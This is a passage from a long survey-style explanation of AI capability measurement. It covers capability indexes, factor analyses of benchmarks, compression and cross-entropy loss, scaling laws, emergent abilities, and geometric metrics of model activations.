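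Part of this agreement is unsurprising, since newer models do better on almost any measure. The relationship may also fail for models beyond the range of the data. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, 24 points above GPT-5. If the relationship still held, that gap would mean nearly five doublings and give Fable 5.2 a horizon of about 64 hours. Nobody can yet check this estimate, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

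Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index that same month. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, cites better-justified estimates of uncertainty as one reason. The formula is the same, but the new method finds a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch AI publishes the average with a 90% interval. Epoch AI fixes the values of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by convention, so those two have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

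The intervals matter when models are close. In October, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 166, but two models with equal averages may still differ, and a gap of a few points may be noise. The 8-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 is also approximate, because Epoch AI changed its method after publishing the first score and before publishing the other. Even when the method stays the same, a model's score can shift slightly whenever new results for other models come in.

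### One ability or several

A single number makes sense if models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, and mostly they do. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

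The wide range of release dates inflates these figures. METR's results run from a version of GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would better test whether the benchmarks agree.

The small difference between 0.79 and 0.68 also matters for construct validity. Psychologists expect a good test of an ability to correlate strongly with other tests of that ability (convergent validity) and less strongly with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). These benchmarks do well on the first and poorly on the second. If a mathematics benchmark predicts coding scores almost as well as it predicts other mathematics scores, its results are weak evidence of mathematical ability in particular.

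Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for further dimensions. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, then the sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component gave positive weight to every benchmark listed and captured about half the variation. It looks like general capability, but the analysis estimated missing scores from those of similar models, which may make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

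The second component was borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at using computers and completing long tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues saw the same pattern in their prediction errors, where Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on an image benchmark.

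The first component may be large because a single underlying ability improves everything at once, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" possibility. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all, which it calls "contingent". Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product.

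If one deep ability underlies the scores, a rising index suggests that models are also improving at things nobody has tested. If the abilities are separate, the index covers only the ones in its benchmarks, and an untested ability may not have improved at all. A benchmark of an unusual skill that no developer had trained for would be a good check, but outsiders don't know what was in the training data.

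Kearns argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. Ilić and Gignac had reported a single "artificial general ability" in 2024, and Kearns looked for it in 4,395 models' results on 19 tasks from one benchmark. A standard factor analysis, which infers hidden variables from the correlations between scores, found a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Larger models tended to score higher on it. When Kearns switched to logistic curves and included model size in the analysis, three factors replaced it, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%.

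The change to logistic curves seems to have split the general factor, because the version with those curves and no information about size gave almost the same result, with 41%, 37% and 14%. Kearns concludes instead that including size showed the general factor to be an illusion. Size does explain part of the agreement between tasks, whose average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 once Kearns allowed for it. The new model predicted results on unseen tasks slightly better than principal components did, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

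A single scale works even less well when it includes people. Most adults find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy but can do little more than guess at GPQA's graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. A single score cannot show that people do better than these models on one test and worse on the other.

Item response theory can deal with this by giving each test taker several abilities and each benchmark a weight for each ability. A version of the index with four abilities, fitted to models and groups of people together, put the leading models of mid-2026 above every human group in scientific knowledge but below human experts on abstract puzzles. This version relies more heavily on assumptions. Most combinations of test taker and benchmark have no score, so the fit yields a single set of abilities only with added assumptions, such as that experts are at least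 as good as other adults at everything. Even then, repeated runs gave different estimates of people's ability on long computer tasks.

### Rating the questions themselves

All these methods infer abilities from the pattern of results across many models, so the abilities they find can change when the models or benchmarks do. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, started from the questions instead. They described 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural science, each with levels from 0 to 5+. GPT-4o used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people on a sample of the questions.

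The ratings show what each benchmark measures. Zhou and colleagues call a benchmark sensitive to an ability if its questions require a wide range of levels of that ability, averaging at least 2. They call it specific if its questions require little of other abilities. None of the 20 benchmarks met both standards. One meant to measure medical calculation mostly tested whether a model could find the relevant details in a long text.

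To estimate a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues select the questions at each level whose other demands are no higher than that level, so that a failure is less likely to be due to a different demand. The ability is roughly the level at which the model succeeds half the time, and testing other models does not change it. By contrast, earlier factor analyses of different collections of models disagreed about how many abilities there are. According to Zhou and colleagues, one found three factors and another found only one.

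Such a profile can explain results that seem to conflict. A small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K's word problems but 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, although both benchmarks are meant to test mathematical reasoning. The model's ability in quantitative reasoning was 4.5. A typical GSM8K question requires level 2, while many of the hard OlymMATH questions require 4 or 5 on several scales at once.

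The profiles of the 15 models in the study are also evidence against a single general ability. Larger models had higher levels on the knowledge scales, whereas models trained to reason at length gained mainly in quantitative and logical reasoning, identifying relevant information and understanding other minds. A single index would have shown both kinds of improvement simply as a higher number.

A description of abilities should also predict results on questions that a model has not seen. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to do this from the 18 ratings and how hard each question is to guess. When given one question that the model had answered correctly and one that it had got wrong, the program gave the correctly answered question the higher chance of success 84% of the time on familiar kinds of task, 81% on new tasks and 75% on new benchmarks. Predicting from the model's average score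 would do no better than guessing at random, because every question would get the same chance of success.

The present scales suit older language models better than the leading ones of late 2026. They leave out vision and robotics, and the collection has very few good questions at level 5 or above. A model that answers nearly all the questions correctly has an ability above 5, but the study's questions can't measure how far above. The scales therefore need harder questions as much as any saturated benchmark does.

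## Measuring how well a model predicts its data

Researchers can measure a language model's loss, the average error of its predictions, without writing test questions. They need only text the model has not seen, and they can switch to newer text whenever models may have trained on the old text.

The standard measure is the cross-entropy loss. Each token's score is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it as the next token, with the minus sign dropped. The loss is the average score, in units called nats. If a model gives the four tokens of a very short text probabilities of 50%, 25%, 10% and 2%, the scores are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 3.91, and the loss is 2.07 nats.

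Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss in nats, so a loss of 2.5 nats gives a perplexity of 12.2. This means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 12 equally likely tokens. At a loss of 2.3 nats, the perplexity is 10.0.

### Better prediction is better compression

A model that predicts a text well can also store it in a smaller file. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) does this with arithmetic coding. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens in proportion to the probabilities the model gives them. The actual first token's share becomes the new interval, which the sender divides in the same way for the second token, and so on. The sender then transmits a binary number inside the final interval. The receiver has the same model, so they can repeat the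 divisions and identify each token as the one whose share contains the number.

A token with a probability of 1/2 halves the interval and adds one bit to the file. A token with a probability of 1/4 adds two bits, and one with a probability of 1/100 adds about 6.6. The length of the file is therefore the model's total loss on the text, in bits instead of nats. At a loss of 2.5 nats per token, a million-token text takes up about 451 kilobytes. At 2.3 nats, it takes up about 415, or 8% less.

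Delétang and colleagues applied this to enwik9, the first billion bytes of a copy of English Wikipedia. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, reduced it to 8.3% of its original size, while the common compression program gzip reduced it to 32.3%. Although Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, it also compressed pieces of photographs to less than half their size, smaller than the image format PNG made them.

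A good compressor cannot always be turned into a good predictor. In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) proved that any good predictor yields a compressor that is equally good to within two bits per text on average. The converse holds for compressors that keep their outputs in the same alphabetical order as their inputs. For other compressors, it can fail badly if one-way functions exist, as most of cryptography assumes. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. This failure may explain why attempts to build language models from ordinary compressors have given poor results.

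### The Hutter Prize

The argument for compression as a measure of intelligence is that a compressor has to find regularities, and finding the less obvious ones requires something like understanding. A program that models only English spelling needs several bits to encode the last digits of "17 × 23 = 391", while one that can multiply needs hardly any. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) traces the theory to Ray Solomonoff, who described an ideal predictor in 1964. This predictor is equivalent to a perfect compressor, which would reduce any data to its Kolmogorov complexity. Nobody can compute either, but the theory suggests that real programs get closer to the ideal as the compressed files they produce get smaller.

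Marcus Hutter, who helped devise the universal intelligence formula, has offered a prize on this basis since 2006. According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, entrants must compress enwik9, a file of Wikipedia text, at least 1% better than the current record, using less than 10 gigabytes of memory and about 50 hours. The size of the decompression program counts towards the total, so entrants gain nothing by storing the text in the program. The latest record, from September 2024, is 110.8 megabytes, 5% below the best result of 2019. Hutter has paid out €29,945 of the €500,000.

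Goertzel objected to the prize in a comment under *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (2011), an essay he wrote with Jared Wigmore. He expected small gains to come from tuning the statistics of existing compressors, which would do little for AGI. He agreed that a human-like mind connected to a compressor would do very well, but suspected there might be no feasible progress between such tuning and a human-like mind.

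The winning entries mostly support his view. The latest, *fx2-cmix*, added some language processing to the previous winner, but its other main changes were to the dictionary step, the order of the Wikipedia articles and the conversion of Wikipedia's format. But Goertzel seems to have been wrong about the middle ground. Language models compress text far better than gzip and have many useful abilities, though they are not human-like minds.

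The Hutter Prize excludes models like Chinchilla because of their size. Chinchilla would compress enwik9 to about 83 megabytes, but the model itself takes up 140 gigabytes, so the total is 140 times the size of the original file. Counting the model's size is harsh, but it guards against memorisation. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so it may have partly memorised the text it was compressing. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calculates that a model one terabyte larger than its rival that compresses better by 0.01 bits per byte would need to compress about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its size. The essay proposes testing models on future edits to Wikipedia, which they can't have memorised, and rewarding each new entry only for what it adds to the current champion's predictions.

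### Do better compressors score higher on benchmarks?

Models divide text into tokens in different ways, so their losses per token are not comparable. Suppose model A divides a passage of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens and has a loss of 2.5 nats per token, for a total of 625 nats. Model B uses longer tokens, so it divides the passage into only 200, and its loss is 3.0 nats per token, for a total of 600 nats. B predicts the passage better, even though its perplexity per token is 20 and A's is 12. Converting the totals to bits and dividing by the number of characters gives 0.90 bits per character for A and 0.87 for B.

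*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used bits per character to compare 31 models from many organisations. The test text consisted of recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, with about 100 million characters of each. Every model received the same amount of preceding text, because more context makes prediction easier. The correlation between bits per character and average score on 12 benchmarks was −0.93, so bits per character accounted for about 86% of the variation in average scores. A straight line fitted to these results predicted a model's average score with a typical error of about 3 points.

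The correlation between compression and benchmark scores was much weaker when the text did not suit the benchmark, for example when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of ordinary web pages. They left three Qwen models out of the mathematics analysis. Those models scored higher than their compression predicted and showed signs of having been trained on benchmark questions. Compression can therefore help detect inflated scores. But a close correlation does not show that compression is intelligence, since larger models with more training tend to do better at both compression and benchmarks.

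*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the coding part with newer models and at first found no clear correlation. Some models formatted their answers badly, and others had probably seen benchmark-like exercises during training. The researchers then gave every model the same brief extra training and tested it on a wider range of coding tasks. The correlation returned, at −0.956, but it was between bits per character and the logarithm of the score. If a fall of 0.1 bits per character raises a score from 20 to 30, the next 0.1 would raise it to 45, whereas a straight line would give 40. The logarithmic curve had half the error of a straight line (0.057 against 0.115), though the two figures may not be comparable, because the first appears to be in logarithms of scores.

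Both studies tested language models on their own. *Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) extends the measure to models with tools by counting the bits a system still needs to reconstruct a target, such as a sequence of chess moves. Adding tools and other components reduced this count in all five of the paper's small experiments.

### Scaling laws

Developers rely on loss mainly because they can forecast it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that the loss of language models falls predictably as they grow. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the formula most researchers now use, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022. With simpler symbols, it is:

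loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers find the other values by fitting the formula to the results of many training runs. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict every word of a text.

Suppose E is 1.7, each of the other two terms is 0.4, and the exponents a and b are both 0.3. The loss is then 2.5. Using ten times as many parameters halves the second term, and using ten times as much data halves the third, so the loss falls to 2.1. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so this takes about 100 times as much compute. The next hundredfold increase lowers the loss to 1.9, and the one after that to 1.8, so each increase lowers the loss by half as much as the one before.

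The formula lets developers test ideas on small models before they pay for a large one. Benchmarks are less helpful at that stage because small models often do no better than chance on them. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) chose its training methods entirely by loss on held-out text and ran benchmarks only at the end. The benchmark results followed trends similar to those in the loss. Researchers also use loss to estimate how much compute a new method saves.

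Such forecasts can go wrong. Kaplan's team concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, so several early models were trained on too little data. Hoffmann's team found that both should grow at the same rate. Later work traced the disagreement to details such as how to count parameters and how to adjust the training settings for each model size. Lourie and colleagues found that the settings matter most. When they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, no scaling law was visible, and they needed 256 to estimate one accurately. A developer who tunes a new method carefully and the old one carelessly could mistake the effect of the tuning for progress.

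### When smooth gains look sudden

Loss falls smoothly as models get larger, but scores on particular tasks sometimes jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that one could not have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

Some of these jumps result from how tasks are scored. Suppose a task has ten steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes 11% of such tasks (0.8 to the tenth power). At 90% per step it completes 35%, and at 95% it completes 60%. A 15-point gain in accuracy per step therefore turns a model that fails most of these tasks into one that completes most of them.

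Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that scoring methods explain most of the evidence for abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. On arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models seemed to improve suddenly with size when only a completely correct answer counted. When they rescored the same answers by how many digits were wrong, the improvement was gradual. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets half the steps right completes only about one ten-step task in a thousand, so it will probably score zero on a test of 100. With more questions, even the smallest GPT-3 models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

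Other researchers have found jumps that remain when the scoring method changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same data. Accuracy on MMLU, which consists of four-option exam questions, stayed near the 25% expected from guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. The probability that the models gave to the correct option, a continuous measure, followed the same pattern.

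A third measure, the Brier score, did improve before the loss reached 2.2. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to all the options, so lower is better. Du and colleagues reply that a better Brier score does not always mean more ability, and a simple calculation supports them. A model that picks one of four options at random and gives it a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5. If it instead gives each option 25%, its score improves to 0.75, though it is no better at picking the right answer.

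Chance in training can also produce jumps. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models that differed only in their random starting values, known as seeds. On some tasks the models split into two groups, those that had learned the task and those that hadn't, and the split remained under continuous measures. The share that succeeded grew gradually with size. Suppose it is 10% for small models, 50% for medium ones and 90% for large ones. A developer who trains one model of each size sees a sudden jump, which could easily appear at a different size next time. The average over many seeds rises steadily.

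*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) tracked models during training, with ten seeds per size. Abilities appeared abruptly, at unpredictable moments, when a model learned which earlier words to attend to for the task. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) mentions the view that larger models are simply better at using the examples and instructions in a prompt, an explanation that doesn't involve a reorganisation inside the model.

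The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some jumps in benchmark scores but not all, and the evidence supports this. When a score jumps, a useful first check is whether a measure that gives partial credit jumps too. If it doesn't, the model has probably made an ordinary improvement that crossed a threshold. The jump can still matter a great deal to someone who needs every step of a task done correctly.

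### How often loss predicts task scores

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend, rose and then fell, or got worse.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds a much more regular pattern, with models of all sizes and training strategies falling on a single curve. The two results are compatible. The second study averaged accuracy over five tasks, which smooths out irregularities in individual tasks. For harder tasks, such as GSM8K's word problems, it measured how well a model predicted the correct answer instead of whether it produced that answer, which is itself a kind of loss. Loss therefore predicts average performance fairly well but is unreliable for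 any particular task.

Average loss doesn't show which tokens a model predicts well. Two models can have the same average loss when one has improved at predicting punctuation and the other at predicting the results of calculations, but only the second is likely to do better at arithmetic. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts task scores from the losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2 percentage points, 44% lower than that of the usual method, which uses average loss.

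Models with equal loss are most likely to have equal ability when they were trained on the same data. Du and colleagues found that their models performed the same at the same loss, regardless of size. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) compared a wider range of models and concluded that the training data determines how loss relates to performance, while size, tokenizer and even major differences in design have little effect. The loss threshold of 2.2 in Du's experiments therefore applies only to models with the same data and tokenizer, and should not be expected in another company's model.

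Models trained on different data should be compared on the same test text, because some texts are harder to predict than others. A loss of 1.0 on repetitive computer code could be a worse result than 2.5 on poetry. But the choice of test text can change which models look better. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared how well models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, answered questions about a passage at the same loss. The RedPajama models did better when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did better when it was measured on computer code in 100 languages.

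### Training after pretraining

Even with the same data, a model with lower loss may perform worse than another after further training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared versions of a one-billion-parameter model that differed only in weight decay, a setting that pushes parameters towards zero during training. The version with the lowest loss, 2.61, did noticeably worse on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning than versions with losses of 2.62 and 2.71.

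Reinforcement learning weakens the link further. The model attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This doesn't reward the model for predicting ordinary text, so its loss on such text can stay the same or rise while it gets better at solving problems. Similarly, Huang and colleagues left fine-tuned models out of their study because those models no longer predict text in general. Their straight line therefore describes models at an intermediate stage of training rather than the ones people use.

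*Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) suggests how much later training can matter. On tests of working through a compression algorithm, QwQ scored 15.7 and Qwen2.5-Coder scored 8.5, though both have 32 billion parameters and the same tokenizer. The paper attributes QwQ's higher score to its training in reasoning. That is plausible, but Qwen2.5-Coder specialises in code, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning training.

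The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the multi-step abilities of reasoning models both to reinforcement learning and to searching for a solution while they answer. Changing the amount of search can change a model's score without any training. Gemini 4 Carbon did much worse at mathematics with its reasoning effort turned down, although its parameters, and therefore its loss on any given text, did not change.

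## Measuring what happens inside a model

Loss and benchmark scores both depend on what a model predicts, and two models can make the same predictions in different ways. Suppose one program adds two-digit numbers by looking up each of the 8,100 pairs in a table, while another adds the digits and carries. Both score 100% on two-digit sums, but only the program that carries can also add three-digit numbers. *Levels of AGI* deliberately ignores such differences, but they matter for predicting how a system will do on untested tasks. To make such predictions, researchers can write more tests or look inside the system.

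### The same picture from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small neural networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's response to every possible input. Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred one network over many generations by choosing images they found interesting. The researchers trained the other in the usual way, adjusting its parameters until its picture matched.

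Kumar and colleagues could also draw the response of every unit inside the networks. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and the same units produce both sides of the face. In the trained network, the two sides don't match until the final layer. Changing a single parameter of the bred network can widen the mouth or close an eye, and the result is still a skull. In the trained network, such changes only distort the picture. They call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms do what one could do, and entangled because mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other.

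Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same fault, but their evidence is only suggestive. GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time, as if it had separate mechanisms for counting stationery and animals. GPT-4 gets both right. Kumar and colleagues reply that the fractures may still be there without showing in the answers. That is possible, but then refuting the hypothesis would require evidence from inside the model, because correct answers can't rule it out.

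In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) found that small transformers trained by ordinary next-token prediction learn to represent independent processes separately. They ran five independent hidden processes side by side and merged their outputs into single tokens, so nothing in the data marked the processes as separate. A model that tracks every combination of the five needs 242 dimensions, while one that tracks each process separately needs only 10. The trained models ended up using about 10, even when they had room for all 242.

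Ordinary training therefore doesn't always produce entangled representations. But the data were artificial, and the experiment tested only whether a model keeps different things apart. It didn't test whether the model represents the same thing only once, so it is better evidence against entanglement than against fracture.

### Three numbers from the activations

*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* condenses a language model's internal states into three numbers, because nobody can plot the model's response to every possible text. The paper reports these numbers for eight open models from the Qwen, LLaMA and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using 100 general-purpose prompts.

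One number is the minimum next-token entropy. For a single prediction, the entropy is:

H = −Σ p log p ÷ log V

Here p is the probability of each token and V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. The researchers average H over the prompts at each text length and keep the lowest average. If the averages are 0.40 after 20 tokens, 0.31 after 80 and 0.33 after 150, the minimum entropy is 0.31.

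The other two numbers describe how widely the activations spread. For each token, a layer of the model produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, which one can picture as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Many tokens give a cloud of points, which may be round like a ball or long and thin like a needle. The eigenvalues of the cloud's covariance matrix, written λ₁ to λ_K, are its variances along its own perpendicular axes. The two formulas are:

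participation ratio = (λ₁ + … + λ_K)² ÷ (λ₁² + … + λ_K²)

effective rank = exp(−Σ q log q)

In the second formula, q is each eigenvalue's share of the total. If a cloud of points in four dimensions has eigenvalues (4, 0, 0, 0), all the points lie on a line, and the participation ratio is 4² ÷ 4², or 1. If the eigenvalues are (1, 1, 1, 1), the ratio is 4² ÷ 4, or 4.

| Eigenvalues | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
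|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 0, 0 | 1.6 | 1.75 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 |

Both formulas estimate how many dimensions are in use, but the effective rank gives more weight to small eigenvalues. The revised version of the paper divides both results by the number of eigenvalues, so a needle in four dimensions gets 0.25 and a ball gets 1. The profile records the highest value of each across different lengths of text.

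Models with similar scores or sizes differed in their internal measurements. Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B did about equally well on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, but Qwen-3B's activations were much more compact. LLaMA-3B and LLaMA-8B were 0.2 points apart on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but the smaller model's predictions were less confident and its activations were more spread out. Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B are similar in size, but Mistral-7B had the second-lowest entropy of the eight models and a moderate participation ratio, while Qwen-7B had a higher entropy and the second-lowest participation ratio.

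The researchers infer that such models use different strategies to reach their answers, but the metrics can't establish that, because the same computation can produce clouds of different shapes. Suppose a layer multiplies one of its four outputs by 10 and the next layer divides it by 10. The model's answers stay the same, but the eigenvalues change from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (100, 1, 1, 1), and the participation ratio falls from 4 to 1.06.

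### What eight models can show

The researchers correlated the three metrics with scores on BBH, IFEval and MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The nine correlations ranged from about −0.75 to −0.32, so models with higher scores tended to be more confident and to have more compact activations. Only the correlation between entropy and BBH was statistically significant. The revised paper calls internal measures and benchmark scores "related but distinct", which fits these results better than calling them unrelated.

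With eight models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.71 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were −0.7, a study of this size would miss it about half the time, whereas a study of 30 models would almost always detect it. Seven of the nine correlations were between −0.65 and −0.75, strong enough to account for roughly 42% to 56% of the variation in scores. But an observed correlation of −0.70 from eight models is compatible with a true value from about zero to −0.94.

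Model size may explain much of the link. Minimum entropy correlated at −0.85 with the logarithm of parameter count, and larger models generally score higher. If scores also correlated at 0.85 with size, size alone would produce a correlation of about −0.72 between entropy and scores. Researchers would have to compare models of equal size to show that entropy predicts scores beyond what size does. In addition, five of the eight models are Qwen models, so the eight are not independent.

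The researchers also designed two tests to match their metrics. In one, a model reads "She deposited money at the", judges whether the phrase is ambiguous, and then uses a hint about a muddy shore to choose between a bank branch and a river bank. In the other, it continues patterns such as DYDYDY. Test results correlated significantly with the corresponding metrics, but the results came from the same eight models, so model size could explain these correlations too.

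Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. They trained 108 models with 4 to 75 million parameters, varying size, amount of data and training settings in a controlled way. They mainly measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, the parameters that turn a model's final activations into a score for each token. A higher rank usually went with a lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Models with 28 million parameters and nearly the same loss had effective ranks from 40 to 80 on a scale that runs to 100.

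Training settings explained much of this. Larger batches (more examples per parameter update) raised the effective rank without reliably improving the model. Kulkarni and colleagues also measured final-layer activations, which are closer to what Latent Performance Profiling uses. These varied little between training settings and did not explain differences in performance. The researchers conclude that no existing geometric measure reliably predicts performance, and they recommend comparing only models trained under matched settings, a condition the Qwen, LLaMA and Mistral models don't meet.

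Their experiments did find one practical use for effective rank, which was detecting a weakness that loss did not show. Some of the smallest models had a good loss but a very low effective rank, and they got much worse when the researchers stored their parameters at lower precision to save memory.

### Fifty models and three benchmarks

A participation ratio covers all the variation in a model's activations, most of which may have nothing to do with whether an answer is correct. *Same Benchmark, Same Subspace* (Kim and Lee, 2026) examines only the variation related to correctness. Its method, readout subspace analysis, finds the few directions that best separate correct answers from incorrect ones on a benchmark, then measures how closely those directions align between models, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

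Kim and Lee analysed 50 models from six architecture families on the benchmarks MMLU, AGIEval and MedQA (a medical test). Even models with unrelated designs had an alignment of up to 0.87 on the same benchmark, compared with about 0.001 for random directions. Alignment between benchmarks was usually near zero, with some overlap where two benchmarks make similar demands. They conclude that the benchmark, not the model, determines this geometry. Random directions are a weak baseline, though, because any two models given the same questions are likely to share some structure.

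This result is compatible with the different profiles of Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B. If only 5 of a model's 1,000 dimensions separate right answers from wrong ones, changing the spread in the other 995 could greatly change its participation ratio without affecting those 5. Different profiles are therefore weak evidence that two models reach their answers differently. Shared directions don't prove a shared method either, because a program that looks up sums and one that adds digit by digit could both store the result in the same place.

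*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compared the directions that mark correct answers to science questions, biology questions and questions that invite popular misconceptions in each of five small models. No two directions had a similarity above 0.31, and most pairs were below 0.17, which supports the finding that benchmarks differ. Evaluators therefore can't expect one direction in a model to measure how often it is right on all kinds of questions.

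Kim and Lee also trained probes, simple programs that pick the correct answer from a model's activations. The probes did at least as well as the models' own written answers. If a probe gets 70% right and the model 62%, the model's benchmark score may partly reflect how well it turns what it represents into an answer. But a probe learns from labelled examples, so some of its accuracy may come from that training rather than from what the model represents. A probe also can't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

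### Predicting orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, avoid that problem by testing how a model learns something new. They call their method an inductive bias probe, because a learner's inductive bias is the kind of pattern it favors when several fit the data. The evaluator chooses a world model, a set of states that should determine the right answers, such as the positions of the pieces in a board game. The evaluator then creates many small datasets whose answers depend only on the state, fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each, and tests each copy on new inputs. If the model uses the states, it should give the same answer to inputs that lead to the same state.

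One experiment used a walker on a line with five positions. Starting from position 1, "right, right, left" and "stay, right" both lead to position 2, so a model that tracks the position should treat the two sequences alike in every new task. A transformer and an LSTM (an older kind of network) both gave a legal move as their top prediction every time, so they would have scored the same on a test of legal moves. But on a scale where 1 is perfect, the LSTM scored 0.78 for treating sequences that end at the same position alike, and the transformer 0.48.

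The best-known experiment concerns gravity. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems that followed Newton's laws. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its force predictions.

Newton's formula multiplies the two masses and divides by the square of the distance. The search gave a different and nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, and did not include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search method did not cause the failure.

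*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the transformer's input format, which encoded each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. The transformer started with no information about which tokens stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers the actual coordinates and added noise during training to make the models more stable.

These transformers learned different things depending on how many past positions they were given. With the last 100, they represented the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). This resembles Johannes Kepler's approach, which described the shapes of orbits without explaining them. With only the last two positions, they represented the forces better than the ellipse's dimensions, and almost perfectly (about 0.999).

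The Kepler-like transformers also made more accurate predictions, so choosing between the two kinds by prediction error would favor the one that represents the forces less well. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newton-like transformers would perform better in situations unlike their training data, but they only read the forces from the activations and did not test whether the transformers would use them in new tasks.

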